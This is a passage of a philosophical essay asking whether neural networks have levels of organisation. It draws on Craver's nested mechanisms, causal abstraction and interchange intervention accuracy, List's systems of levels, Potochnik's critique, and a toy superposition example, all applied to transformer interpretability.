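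Dewhurst and Isaac consider a neuron, B, that fires as part of a computation in the brain. Another neuron, A, can make B fire by releasing chemicals across a synapse, the small gap between them. A acts on B, so they are on the same level. But neurons can also influence each other through ephaptic coupling, in which a group of neurons together produces an electromagnetic field that affects the timing of B's firing. The field acts on B, so the field and B are on the same level. If A belongs to the group that produces the field, A is on a lower level than the field and therefore lower than B, even though A's action across the synapse puts A and B on the same level.

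They also state the condition that this breaks. Let $F_x$ be everything connected to $x$ by a chain of part-whole relations, and let $[x]$ be everything connected to $x$ by a chain of causal interactions. Local hierarchy realism requires that, for every $x$ in the mechanism,

$$F_x \cap [x] = \varnothing$$

If $x$ is the field, neuron A is in both sets, because it helps make up the field and is causally connected to it through B.

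The example works only if both routes serve the same function. Dewhurst and Isaac contrast it with a surgeon who talks to an awake patient while operating on his brain. Both her conversation and her scalpel affect the patient's speech, but the conversation engages normal speech while the scalpel disrupts it, so these are different phenomena with different mechanisms. Researchers still dispute whether ephaptic coupling does anything useful in a healthy brain. In the best evidence Dewhurst and Isaac cite, from 2019, slow waves of activity crossed a cut in hippocampal tissue that ruled out synaptic transmission.

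Transformers have a rough counterpart. A head in layer 20 receives the output of a head in layer 3 only as part of the residual stream. If the later head interacts with the earlier one, the two share a level. But if it interacts with the stream, it shares a level with the stream, and the earlier head's output is only part of that. Defenders of nesting have a better reply here than in the brain. Dewhurst and Isaac stress that the electromagnetic field is not just the sum of what individual neurons do, whereas the residual stream is a sum, so researchers can often follow one head's contribution through it.

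Mechanists could also stop using causal interactions to assign levels and rely on composition alone. Dewhurst and Isaac acknowledge that some of Craver's remarks suggest this. They think it gives up too much, because it leaves nothing to distinguish a mechanism from any other collection of causes and parts. That would matter to a metaphysician who wants mechanisms to be a special kind of structure, but less to someone who wants to know which heads produce "Austin".

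### Choosing the parts

*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) raises the objection most relevant to interpretability. A neuron releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. Textbooks explain this in terms of membranes, channels and ions. Franklin-Hall imagines instead dividing the neuron crosswise into four chunks and explaining its behaviour as each chunk changing the state of the next. This would be a poor explanation, yet the chunks pass Craver's test, because interfering with a chunk changes what the neuron releases and stimulating the neuron changes what each chunk does.

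Bad parts are just as easy to find in a neural network. One example is the set of all odd-numbered neurons in an MLP block. Ablating them will probably damage the model's ability to name capitals, and asking the model for a capital will change their activations. The set passes the test, although the numbering is arbitrary and the set has no function of its own.

Craver also wants components to have stable properties, but Franklin-Hall argues that this doesn't exclude arbitrary chunks. A quarter of a neuron keeps the properties that matter for the neuron's behaviour for as long as the neuron behaves that way. Saying that the right parts are those that scientists recognise doesn't help much either, because it doesn't explain what makes them right. If nothing separates components from arbitrary chunks, it makes no sense to ask which components are exactly one level down.

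A mechanist can use Simon's near-decomposability and require the parts of a component to interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside it. The odd-numbered neurons would fail, as they have no special connection to one another. This narrows the choice of components, but how much depends on whether the network's interactions divide clearly into strong and weak. Franklin-Hall concludes only that the mechanists' account is incomplete. Interpretability also lacks a complete account of how to choose components, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) looks to the philosophy of science for help. Craver's test can help only once someone has proposed a part to check.

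### What local levels give up

Craver's general defence is that levels of mechanisms are local. It makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is higher or lower than part of a kidney, because neither contributes to what the other does. By the same reasoning, a head that helps name capitals is neither above nor below a neuron that helps only with French grammar.

This means giving up three of the five conditions for a strict hierarchy. Uniqueness fails because a different phenomenon may require a different division into parts. Total order fails because most pairs of items can't be ranked relative to each other. Single placement fails because an item has a level only relative to a mechanism, and an attention head with several roles belongs to several mechanisms at once.

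If levels are nested mechanisms, each level is composed of the next one down only by definition, because the next level down is whatever the direct components are, however mixed. In Eronen's example, the components of a rod cell's mechanism range from large segments of the cell to single ions. A circuit made of features and whole attention heads could break a strict hierarchy, but this view allows it.

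Craver still holds that the organised components jointly realise what the whole does, and he rejects any higher-level property that they could not explain under the relevant conditions. But the whole need not be a single object. Craver and colleagues give the example of riverbank erosion, a process that has components but that no single thing performs. So a mechanism for something a model does might extend beyond the model, which matters for Potochnik's wider criticism of levels.

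The account leaves a separate branching hierarchy for each behaviour. A researcher can say that a particular head is at a lower level than a particular behaviour, but "features are at a lower level than circuits" is true only as a generalisation about particular features and the circuits they work in. Researchers can still explain downwards from wholes to parts, but only one behaviour at a time, and the account does not guarantee that these explanations will add up to the understanding of the whole model that Olah and colleagues hoped for.

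## Levels as more and less abstract descriptions

Craver's levels are local, but they still apply to things. An attention head, for example, is at a lower level than the behaviour it helps to produce. Another way to relax the strict hierarchy is to assign levels to descriptions instead, so that a neuron has no level of its own. A description that lists every neuron's activation is then at a lower level than one that mentions only "Texas" and "capital", because it keeps distinctions that the other omits.

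*Levels: Descriptive, Explanatory, and Ontological* (List, 2019) gives one reason for the change. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so it is hard to say which level it belongs to. This difficulty goes away if levels sort facts about the computer rather than the computer itself.

Vilas and colleagues distinguish levels of abstraction from Marr's levels, which they call levels of explanation, and from levels of physical organisation, which are based on scale in space and time. They describe the three classifications as "orthogonal". For example, some neuroscientists explain thinking by signals passing between particular neurons, and others by movement through a space of states that a whole population of neurons represents. Either account could be compatible with the same algorithm.

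The classifications are independent, but findings under one still constrain the other. Vilas and colleagues note that a choice of components limits which algorithms a researcher can propose. They give the example of speech research. Researchers had long supposed that the brain cuts the stream of sound into segments, and they made progress on how it does so by studying the rhythms of large groups of neurons instead of the wiring of circuits. Vilas and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers mostly pick a level of abstraction because earlier studies used it. Causal abstraction offers a better test of whether a choice is legitimate.

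### Intervening and translating

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this definition, with activations as the variables and weights supplying the rules. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order. Intervening on it means replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value and running everything else as before.

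Call the detailed model $L$ and the simpler one $H$. An alignment map connects them. It gives each variable of $H$ its own group of variables in $L$, and it specifies which states of the group count as which values of the high-level variable. No low-level variable may belong to two groups, though some may belong to none. Let $\tau$ be the translation from states of $L$ to states of $H$ that results. If $i$ is an intervention that sets one or more whole groups in $L$, let $\omega(i)$ be the matching intervention in $H$. Then $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ if, for every such $i$ that the map covers,

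$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. Both must give the same result.

This is much stricter than requiring the same outputs. The two algorithms for the Dallas sentence, lookup and memorisation, both output "Austin". Their outputs differ only when someone intervenes on the computation to change the state from Texas to California.

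### Interchange interventions

Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, and many interventions would put it into states that no text ever produces. They therefore often use interchange interventions, which replace activations in one run of the network with activations from another. They run the network on a source input and record the activations of the group that supposedly carries some high-level variable. Then they run it on a base input, overwrite that group with the recorded activations, and let the run continue. They make the matching swap in the high-level model and compare its output with the network's. In the Dallas experiment, researchers did much the same thing when they put California features from the Oakland sentence into the original run.

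Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree. For $N$ pairs of base and source inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\tau(y_k) = \hat{y}_k\right]$$

where $y_k$ is the network's output after the $k$-th swap, $\hat{y}_k$ is the high-level model's output after the matching swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree and 0 if not. A high score means little if most swaps should leave the answer alone. Swapping Dallas for Houston tests almost nothing, because both cities are in Texas.

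### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

This relation interests philosophers because it may settle what it means for a physical system to carry out one algorithm and not another. In the 1960s, Putnam proposed that the system's states should map onto the algorithm's states so that the transitions match. Both Putnam and John Searle later argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy, because someone who can choose the mapping freely can find almost any computation in almost any object.

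Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions. They start from the view that explaining something means knowing what would have made it turn out differently. If a simple model is a causal abstraction of a network, people can use it to work out correctly, in the model's own terms, what would have changed the network's behaviour, and to guide their attempts to control the network.

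Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs share a relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and then compares the results. In earlier experiments that Geiger and colleagues summarise, researchers trained a neural network on the task and looked for a group of neurons that represented "the first pair match". They found none. When they rotated the axes of a hidden layer, so that the variables were directions rather than neurons, the algorithm was a good abstraction of the network.

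Geiger and colleagues allow a researcher to redefine the low-level variables before grouping them, a step they call translation. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after a suitable translation. Which translations count as suitable matters a great deal because, as they acknowledge, a recent theorem shows that if every translation is allowed, nearly any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

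This doesn't worry them much, because they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. Suppose a child does well on the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the general algorithm, she should also do well on the task with shapes and arrows. If she fails, the first experiment did not show the ability the researchers thought it did. They cite work from 2025 in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict whether language models would get variants of a task right, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

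### Two abstractions of one network

A very small network is enough to show what sort of ordering this gives. It copies three inputs $x_1, x_2, x_3$ into three hidden units $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and outputs their sum. Here are two simpler accounts of how it works:

- Model A computes $s = x_1 + x_2$ and then outputs $s + x_3$.
- Model B computes $t = x_2 + x_3$ and then outputs $x_1 + t$.

For model A, the alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $s$, with their sum as the value of $s$, and assigns $h_3$ to the input it copies. For model B, the map assigns $h_2$ and $h_3$ to $t$, with their sum as the value of $t$, and assigns $h_1$ to $x_1$.

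On the input (1, 2, 3), the network and both models output 6. If we replace the first two hidden units with their values from a source input that begins 4, 1, then $(h_1, h_2)$ becomes (4, 1) and the network outputs 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. In model A, this swap sets $s$ to 5, and the output is also 5 + 3 = 8. If we instead start from (1, 2, 3) and set $(h_2, h_3)$ to (0, 1), the network outputs 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. In model B, this sets $t$ to 1, and the output is also 1 + 1 = 2. The outputs match for any other numbers too, so A and B are both causal abstractions of the network, with perfect scores.

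Neither A nor B is an abstraction of the other. For A to be an abstraction of B, with inputs and output matched to themselves, $t$ would have to determine $s$. But the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 3) both give $t = 5$, while $s$ is 3 for the first and 2 for the second. The same argument, with $s$ and $t$ swapped, shows that B is not an abstraction of A.

A researcher also cannot combine them into one model with both $s$ and $t$ in it, because $s$ and $t$ both depend on $h_2$. Suppose the input is (1, 2, 3) and the researcher sets $s$ to 5. If $(h_1, h_2)$ is (4, 1), then $t = h_2 + h_3$ is 4, but if it is (1, 4), then $t$ is 7. Both settings make $s$ equal to 5 and give an output of 8, so setting $s$ to 5 does not determine $t$.

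Abstraction therefore gives a partial order. The network is below both A and B, and a simpler model that just outputs $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is above both, but neither A nor B is above the other. The network, A and the simplest model form a ladder, but that ladder leaves out B. Some ladders of descriptions may still be useful. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) extends Marr's scheme to five levels of functional description to compare theories of consciousness. Such an ordering can be sound for the descriptions it includes without ranking all the others.

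Total order and uniqueness both fail in this example, and single placement doesn't apply, since $h_2$ helps make up $s$ in one description and $t$ in the other. The definition doesn't require realisation by parts either. A researcher can include variables from outside the network, such as the surrounding text, in the low-level model.

Models A and B also perform two additions in sequence, whereas the network adds all three numbers in one step and never computes $x_1 + x_2$ separately. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that one can often flatten a computation with several layers into fewer, or spread it over more, so a network's depth is partly a choice of implementation. They recommend the most concise explanation that is faithful to the network's parts. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help us choose between A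 and B, which are equally concise.

The result that neither model is an abstraction of the other depends on using only their original variables. B can be turned into A if new variables are allowed. We can define a new variable in B, $s = t + x_1 - x_3$. On ordinary runs, $s$ equals $x_1 + x_2$, and B's output, $x_1 + t$, equals $s + x_3$. Setting $s$ to 5 requires replacing the rule $t = x_2 + x_3$ with $t = 5 - x_1 + x_3$. On the input (1, 2, 3), $t$ becomes 7 and the output is 8, the same as A's output when its $s$ is set to 5.

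This satisfies the equation, but the experimenter has to rewire $t$ rather than just set it to a value. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit for the matching task. They understand why someone would deny that the circuit carries out the algorithm, but they think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation. If they are right, A and B are tied, because each is an abstraction of the other. If translations may only mix variables within a single layer, A and B are unranked again.

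### List's systems of levels

List reached the same conclusion about order without mentioning neural networks. In his 2019 paper, a system of levels consists of a collection of levels and a collection of mappings between them. A mapping runs from a lower level to a higher one when the facts at the lower level fix the facts at the higher, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. There are three conditions:

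1. If there are mappings from $L$ to $L'$ and from $L'$ to $L''$, there is also the combined mapping from $L$ to $L''$.
2. Every level has a mapping to itself that changes nothing.
3. There is at most one mapping from any level to any other.

None of these requires every pair of levels to be comparable. List's example is biology and geology. Physical facts presumably fix both the biological and the geological facts, but the biological facts don't fix the geological ones, or vice versa. A system whose levels form a single ordered sequence is a special case, and so is a system with a bottom level.

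The simplest systems of this kind consist of ways of sorting possibilities into classes, where a coarser sorting merges classes of a finer one. The three-input network is an example. Model A puts two hidden states in the same class if they have the same $h_1 + h_2$ and the same $h_3$, so it merges (4, 1, 3) with (1, 4, 3). Model B keeps those two apart because they differ in $h_1$. But it merges (1, 2, 3) with (1, 0, 5), which Model A keeps apart, so neither sorting is a coarser version of the other.

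List also allows the facts at two distinct levels to determine each other, as those at A and B would if every translation were legitimate. In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz therefore describe his systems as preorders, in which two levels can be tied or not ranked against each other.

List's relation is weaker than causal abstraction, since it concerns only which facts determine which others. For example, a description of the network that records $h_1$ and $h_3$ exactly, but only whether $h_2$ is odd or even, is a valid coarsening of the hidden states. But changing $h_2$ from 2 to 4 raises the output by two without changing the description, so no causal model that uses this description as its intermediate variable could predict the sum.

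Another difference concerns translation between levels. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) argues that lower-level facts can determine higher-level facts that nobody can state in lower-level terms. If there are infinitely many possible lower-level states, there are uncountably many sets of them. A language has only countably many sentences, so it can't describe most of those sets, and a higher-level fact may well correspond to one it can't describe. The argument doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, because computers store activations with limited precision, so the network has finitely many states. In principle someone could list all the states in which it represents Texas, but the list might be hopelessly long, and an alignment map is useful only if it is short enough for researchers to find and apply.

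### Testing the measures

All of this assumes that researchers can tell when a proposed abstraction is correct. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty measures on ten systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. One was a simulated gas, with individual particles at the low level and a gas law at the high level. Another was the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, simulated transistor by transistor and compared with simulations of its logic gates and its instructions. A third was a small transformer compiled from a known sorting program. For each system, they made faulty versions of the explanation and checked whether each measure could distinguish them from the correct one.

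Measures that only compare outputs, or only check whether information is present inside the system, did badly. Measures based on causal abstraction did best overall, but not all of them were reliable. In six further experiments, each with a deliberately hidden fault, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the faults. One weakness is that it scores only the final output, so a high-level model can get a perfect score while misdescribing the intermediate steps.

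Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error. It averages the mismatch between the two routes over many random interventions, including interventions on several variables at once. It also adds noise to the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if those variables are as irrelevant as the explanation implies. The new measure caught all six faults, but it missed two of them without the noise test. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to expose a faulty explanation, though rare errors require more. Catching an explanation that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs takes on the order of $1/p$ interventions, however large the network.

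The noise test is stricter than the definition of causal abstraction, which lets a high-level model skip intermediate steps. The simplest model of the three-input network skips the hidden units entirely. Noise in those units would change the output, so the model would fail the test unless the researcher assigned the units to one of its variables. Whether it should fail depends on whether leaving out a variable means that the variable has no effect or only that it is more detail than we need. Méloux and colleagues take the first reading, which suits claims that a small circuit is responsible for a behaviour.

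These results are encouraging, but the researchers had worked out the alignment map by hand for the systems in the main benchmark. With a trained language model, finding the map is most of the work, and Méloux and colleagues say that their measure doesn't by itself rule out a contrived map. The measure would also give both A and B a perfect score, since both are correct.

### Does this save only the word?

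Someone who wanted to know how networks are organised may find this view disappointing. Oppenheim and Putnam meant their levels to be levels of nature. If levels belong to descriptions, researchers can have as many as they like, and they can keep using the word only because it no longer describes anything about the network.

Heil, in *Levels of reality*, thinks this is how it should be. He argues that people believe in levels of being because they tacitly assume they can read features of the world off their descriptions of it. Once they drop that assumption, they can still regard psychology and biology as legitimate sciences without supposing the world comes in layers.

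List replies with a version of a familiar argument for scientific realism. Descriptions at different levels are indispensable in science, and it would be a kind of miracle if they worked so well when nothing in reality corresponded to them. But if the success of model A is evidence that the network really has the structure A describes, the success of model B is equally good evidence for the structure B describes. The argument might therefore show that the network has levels, but they would be only partially ordered, which is less than a believer in strict levels would want.

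Abstract descriptions do tell us something about the network, so the complaint goes too far in suggesting otherwise. Consider a model that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and computes the output from the product and $x_3$, with the product of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as its alignment map. Setting $(h_1, h_2)$ to (4, 1) or to (2, 2) gives the same product, but with $x_3 = 3$ the network outputs 8 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the model is wrong. Model A is right because the network responds only to the sum of those two units, and that is a fact about the network, whoever describes it. But this fact concerns which differences between states affect the output, and it leaves open whether $h_1$ and $h_2$ form a group in any further sense. Grouping $h_2$ and $h_3$ works equally well, which suggests that they don't.

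## Complex realisation and the case against levels

Philosophers have often defended abstract descriptions on the ground that they apply to more things. An example from Putnam involves a board with a round hole and a square hole, each an inch across. A cube slightly less than an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, someone could explain this by calculating every possible path of the atoms in the cube and the board, but the explanation would apply only to objects with exactly that atomic structure. An explanation from geometry applies to any rigid objects with those shapes. (By 1975, when he published the example, Putnam had turned against the programme he proposed with Oppenheim.)

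In 2010 Potochnik argued that philosophers who reason this way accept too much of the view they oppose. She thinks two of their assumptions often fail. The first is that a lower-level explanation cites the properties that realise the higher-level ones, as the arrangement of atoms realises the shape of the cube. The second is that a higher-level explanation leaves out only unimportant details.

### What makes a purchase a purchase

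Suppose you put a dollar bill into a vending machine and get a candy bar. This is an economic exchange, but it takes more than the movements of the bill and the candy to make it one. Potochnik imagines a marooned explorer who throws her cash to the wind just as her companion hands her the last candy bar. She has given up money and received candy, but she hasn't bought anything. Your exchange with the machine is a purchase partly because similar bills circulate and have value, because the machine is working normally on behalf of some business, and because you can want candy and enter into agreements.

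Potochnik grants that all of these may be physical facts, but she argues that scientists who study small things have no reason to gather them into one explanation. A physicist might explain how the machine recognises the bill, but that explanation would not mention the circulation of money in other cities.

Her main example comes from biology. Philosophers tend to put genes on a lower level than an organism's traits, but traits also depend on the rest of the organism, its environment and sometimes other organisms. A geneticist who explains how a trait evolved is therefore not describing everything that realises it. A similar problem arises in an example that Alan Garfinkel used to defend higher-level explanations. A rabbit dies because it came within reach of a particular fox or, at a higher level, because there were many foxes in the area. The first fact doesn't realise the second, because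 having many foxes around only makes it more likely that one will be close enough to catch the rabbit.

Without this link, the higher-level explanation is not necessarily more general. One model of when in life an organism should begin to reproduce applies to very many species, even though the genes involved differ. A genetic model of the spread of an advantageous trait influenced by two genes applies regardless of why the trait is advantageous, so each model covers cases that the other does not.

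The same could be true of two explanations of why a language model answers "Austin". One is that the model works out which state Dallas is in and then finds that state's capital. This applies to any model that takes those two steps, whatever parts it uses. The other is that a certain attention head carries information about the city to the end of the sentence. This might also apply when the sentence asks for the city's mayor, where the first explanation doesn't, so neither would simply be more general than the other.

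The other assumption fails because which details matter depends on the purpose of the research, not on generality alone. The most general explanation of why a room went dark is that someone turned off the light, or the bulb burned out, or night fell, or someone drew the curtains, and so on, which tells us very little. Potochnik compares two biologists who want to know why humans have large brains. An evolutionary ecologist looks for the advantage that large brains gave in a particular environment, while a developmental biologist looks for the process that builds them, so each can reasonably leave out details the other needs.

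Potochnik argues that the two biologists might both ask why humans have large brains rather than small ones and still want different answers. This is in reply to the objection that they are explaining different things, or contrasting the same thing with different alternatives.

Other pluralists, such as Elliott Sober, had held that scientists should sometimes prefer general, higher-level explanations and sometimes specific, lower-level ones. Potochnik thinks that the right type of generality always improves an explanation, and that the research project determines which type is right. She prefers to speak of different approaches, which cite different entities and properties, rather than different levels. In *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels*, Potochnik (2021) adds that talk of levels makes the available explanations seem fewer than they are.

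### Parts that skip a level

Potochnik and McGill extended the criticism from explanations to things. They deny that composition proceeds in uniform steps, though they accept that every whole may have smaller parts and don't dispute that lower-level properties determine higher-level ones. Polymers, for example, consist mostly of repeated small molecules, but individual ions are also important ingredients. Ecosystems supposedly consist of populations or communities, but they also contain molecules of food waste. Biologists count both elephants and single-celled creatures as organisms, but a single-celled organism has no cells among its parts.

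Interactions skip levels too. One animal can affect another by eating it, which involves most of the body, or through a pheromone, which is a molecule.

In their version of the camouflaged fish example, the fish passes for a fallen leaf on a stream bed. Its shape, its colouring and its habit of lying on its side all help. The camouflage also depends on the size and colour of the real leaves, and on the fish's predators living in the water, being active by day and hunting by sight. If they hunted by smell, the same fish in the same stream would not be camouflaged from them. The properties that realise the camouflage are therefore not all at the level below the fish.

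Potochnik and McGill propose that ecologists think in terms of scale instead. Two bird species may avoid each other at a scale of ten metres because they compete for nesting sites, but occur together at a scale of ten kilometres because both prefer coniferous forest. An ecologist can draw a boundary where one cause gives way to the other, and Potochnik and McGill call the resulting ranges "quasi levels". The boundaries depend on the system and the research question, so quasi levels do not meet the uniqueness condition, and Potochnik and McGill do not intend them to.

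### Nests instead of levels

In her later work, Potochnik lists six relations used to define levels: composition, spatial scale, timescale, membership in a mechanism, realisation and abstraction. These relations don't all rank things in the same order. If they did, there would be good reason to believe in levels. An elephant and a particle of waste can both be parts of the same ecosystem despite their difference in size. The solder in an old water pipe deforms very slowly, but the whole water system can fail suddenly once enough joints have weakened, so the larger event is the faster one.

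Potochnik argues that choosing any one of these relations and ignoring the others produces nests instead of levels. In a set of Russian dolls, for example, the third doll is inside the second, but this doesn't determine whether it is on the same level as the third doll in another set. People often use levels to make such comparisons, for instance when they talk about "the cellular level" in different animals.

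For example, if the level below an elephant consists of its organs, the level below a sponge must consist of something else, perhaps cells, because sponges have no organs. Either organs are not a level, or elephants and sponges belong to separate systems of levels. Eronen showed that levels of mechanisms have a similar problem.

Potochnik allows that there may be exceptions, such as the four levels of structure that biochemists distinguish in proteins. A transformer's architecture looks like another exception. Its designers usually give every layer the same number of attention heads and neurons, so it is reasonable to place a head in layer 5 at the same level as a head in layer 12. But Sharkey and colleagues reject heads and neurons as the basic units. Features and circuits come from training, and nothing in the design ensures that they are equally uniform.

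### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons are enough to produce a case that resembles the camouflaged fish. Suppose a network stores three features, meaning three properties that an input can have, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

When an input has several features, the network multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds the results to get the activations of the two neurons. A later part of the network, the readout, takes the dot product of the activations with each direction (multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products) and replaces negative results with zero. This is a small version of the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition.

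| Features present | Activations | Reading for $a$ | Reading for $b$ | Reading for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | $(1/2,\ \sqrt{3}/2)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ at strength −1 | $(1/2,\ \sqrt{3}/2)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The network handles $a$ perfectly when it occurs alone. If $b$ is present too, the readings for $a$ and $b$ both fall to a half, and if all three features are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The last row applies only if features can be negative, as a feature for the tone of a text might be. In that row, the neurons are in the same state as when $a$ and $b$ are both present, so no readout could tell the two cases apart.

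The ambiguity remains even if strengths can't be negative. The three directions sum to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activations unchanged. Feature $a$ alone at strength 1 therefore produces the same activations as $a$ at strength 2 with $b$ and $c$ at strength 1.

The readings also depend on the readout weights. Suppose we keep the neurons as they are but read $a$ with the weights $(1,\ 1/\sqrt{3})$ and $b$ with the weights $(0,\ 2/\sqrt{3})$. Each feature's reading is still 1 when it occurs alone. When $a$ and $b$ occur together, both readings are now 1, which is correct. But if either occurs with $c$, its reading drops to 0. This readout is therefore better when $a$ and $b$ often occur together in the inputs, and worse when either often occurs with $c$.

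The readings are less reliable the more often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present at strength 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others. Under the original readout, an input that has $a$ gives the correct reading of 1 only if $b$ and $c$ are both absent, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. That is about 98% if $p$ is 0.01 and 25% if $p$ is 0.5.

Changing $p$ can have an even larger effect on what the neurons indicate. Both activations are zero when none of the three features is present and also when all three are. If $p$ is 0.01, all three features are present in about one in a million of the cases where both activations are zero. If $p$ is 0.9, they are present in more than 99% of those cases. Two zero activations are therefore excellent evidence that $a$ is absent when $p$ is 0.01 and that it is present when $p$ is 0.9.

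The neurons and weights determine what the readings are, and the input statistics affect only how often the readings are right. If "the network represents $a$" just means that the reading for $a$ is high, the neurons and weights are enough to determine whether the network represents $a$. But researchers who call something a Texas feature usually mean that it stands for Texas, and they would withdraw the label if it mostly responded to something else.

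Williams and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect the two senses of "feature" with a distinction from philosophy. The direction is the vehicle of a representation, and the property of the input is its content. Philosophers disagree about what determines content. Candidates include the inputs that produce the vehicle, its effects on behaviour, its relations to other vehicles, and the training examples. The example is a clear case of complex realisation if content depends on the inputs that produce the vehicle, and a weaker case otherwise.

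The example is also extreme, because the interference between two features would normally be much smaller than a half in a space with thousands of dimensions. It shows how a representation can depend on facts beyond the neurons, but not how much this matters in a large model.

### Widening the whole

A defender of strict levels can reply that the whole should include the readout as well as the two neurons. The activations and readout weights together then determine every reading in the table, so realisation by parts holds again. This reply is reasonable because the readout is part of the network, unlike the stream bed, which is not part of the fish.

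But circuits are supposed to consist of features and the connections between them. If a feature includes the weights with which later parts of the network read it, it already includes some of those connections, and it is no longer clear that features are on a lower level than circuits. Several later parts may also read the same direction with different weights. The defender would then have to treat that direction as several features, or as one feature that extends through much of the network.

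Widening the whole in this way still leaves out the input statistics. People could run the same neurons and readout on one collection of texts in which the features almost never coincide and on another in which they usually do. The defender might answer that training has already adjusted the weights to the statistics of the training data, but people often use a network later on different text, whose statistics may differ.

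The whole could be widened further to include the texts. Craver's account allows for mechanisms that extend beyond a single object, but the result would no longer be a hierarchy of the network's own parts. The defender would do better to rank only vehicles. The activations and weights fully determine which directions the network uses and what effects they have. The hierarchy would then not cover the claim that a direction represents Texas, because that is a further claim about how the network relates to its inputs. Researchers could keep realisation by parts, but the hierarchy would leave out much of what they want to know about features.

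### Levels in some places, thickets in others

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, accepts much of this untidiness but still holds that levels are real. He describes them as peaks of regularity and predictability. A plot of how predictable things are against their size would rise around atoms and molecules, for example, and fall in between. Things of similar size often behave alike because the same forces dominate at that size. Dust particles and bacteria both jitter when suspended in water, though they have little else in common.

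Wimsatt also argues against the suspicion that people impose levels on nature. If levels were a matter of convention, we could define a new one each time two things join into a pair. This scheme would be simple and elegant, but few of the resulting units would matter to anything. For example, large organisms do not tend to have cell counts near a power of two, even though cells multiply by dividing in two.

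Wimsatt thinks that levels become less distinct as systems grow more complex, and that other kinds of organisation replace them. One is a "perspective", such as anatomy, physiology or genetics. Each of these divides an organism into parts in its own way, and it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the other way round. When too many problems require several perspectives at once, even the boundaries between perspectives break down, and he calls the result a causal thicket. He believes that neurophysiology, psychology and the social sciences deal mostly with thickets.

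Perspectives that cut across one another can still share a level below them and a level above. Anatomy and physiology divide the body differently, but both study things that are made of molecules and belong to whole organisms. A neural network could be similar, with individual weights and activations at the bottom, the whole network at the top, and features, attention heads and algorithms as overlapping perspectives in between. This fits what we have seen so far better than a strict hierarchy does. Most of the disagreement is about what lies between the weights and the output, not about what a weight is or which word the model produced.

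Wimsatt's best guess is that systems of this kind come from biological or cultural evolution, which favours behaviour that adapts to its context. Training also favours such behaviour, so one might expect thickets in language models too. The arguments for reusable parts count against this expectation, and only experiments can show which tendency is stronger in a given network.

Wimsatt offers robustness as a criterion for such experiments. We should be more confident that something is real if we can detect it in several independent ways. But the ways must be truly independent. Microscopists saw structures called mesosomes in bacteria after several different treatments, but biologists now widely regard them as a by-product of preparing the samples. Two sparse autoencoders that find the same latent might likewise share a flaw.

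Wimsatt points to pockets of order, but Potochnik gives more weight to how often outside influences shape what happens inside them. She accepts that some parts of the world may have levels, but she wants scientists to establish this in each case instead of presuming levels and treating everything else as an exception.

### Levels as a rule of thumb

Brooks and Eronen (2018), in *The significance of 'levels of organisation' for scientific research*, defend levels as a heuristic for structuring scientific problems. According to Potochnik, they welcome the word's ambiguity because it lets scientists express many distinct ideas. Brooks (2013) had already suggested that proponents may see the concept as flexible even though critics call it vacuous. Scientists are also often aware of the exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that biologists who list levels sometimes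 adjust what they mean by "organism" to include single-celled life.

Brooks and Eronen describe using levels to separate a system into components and then relate the components back to the whole. They also describe moving to a different level when research gets stuck, as systems biologists did when they turned from isolated molecules to the dynamics of whole systems. Interpretability researchers made a similar move when they turned from single neurons to directions.

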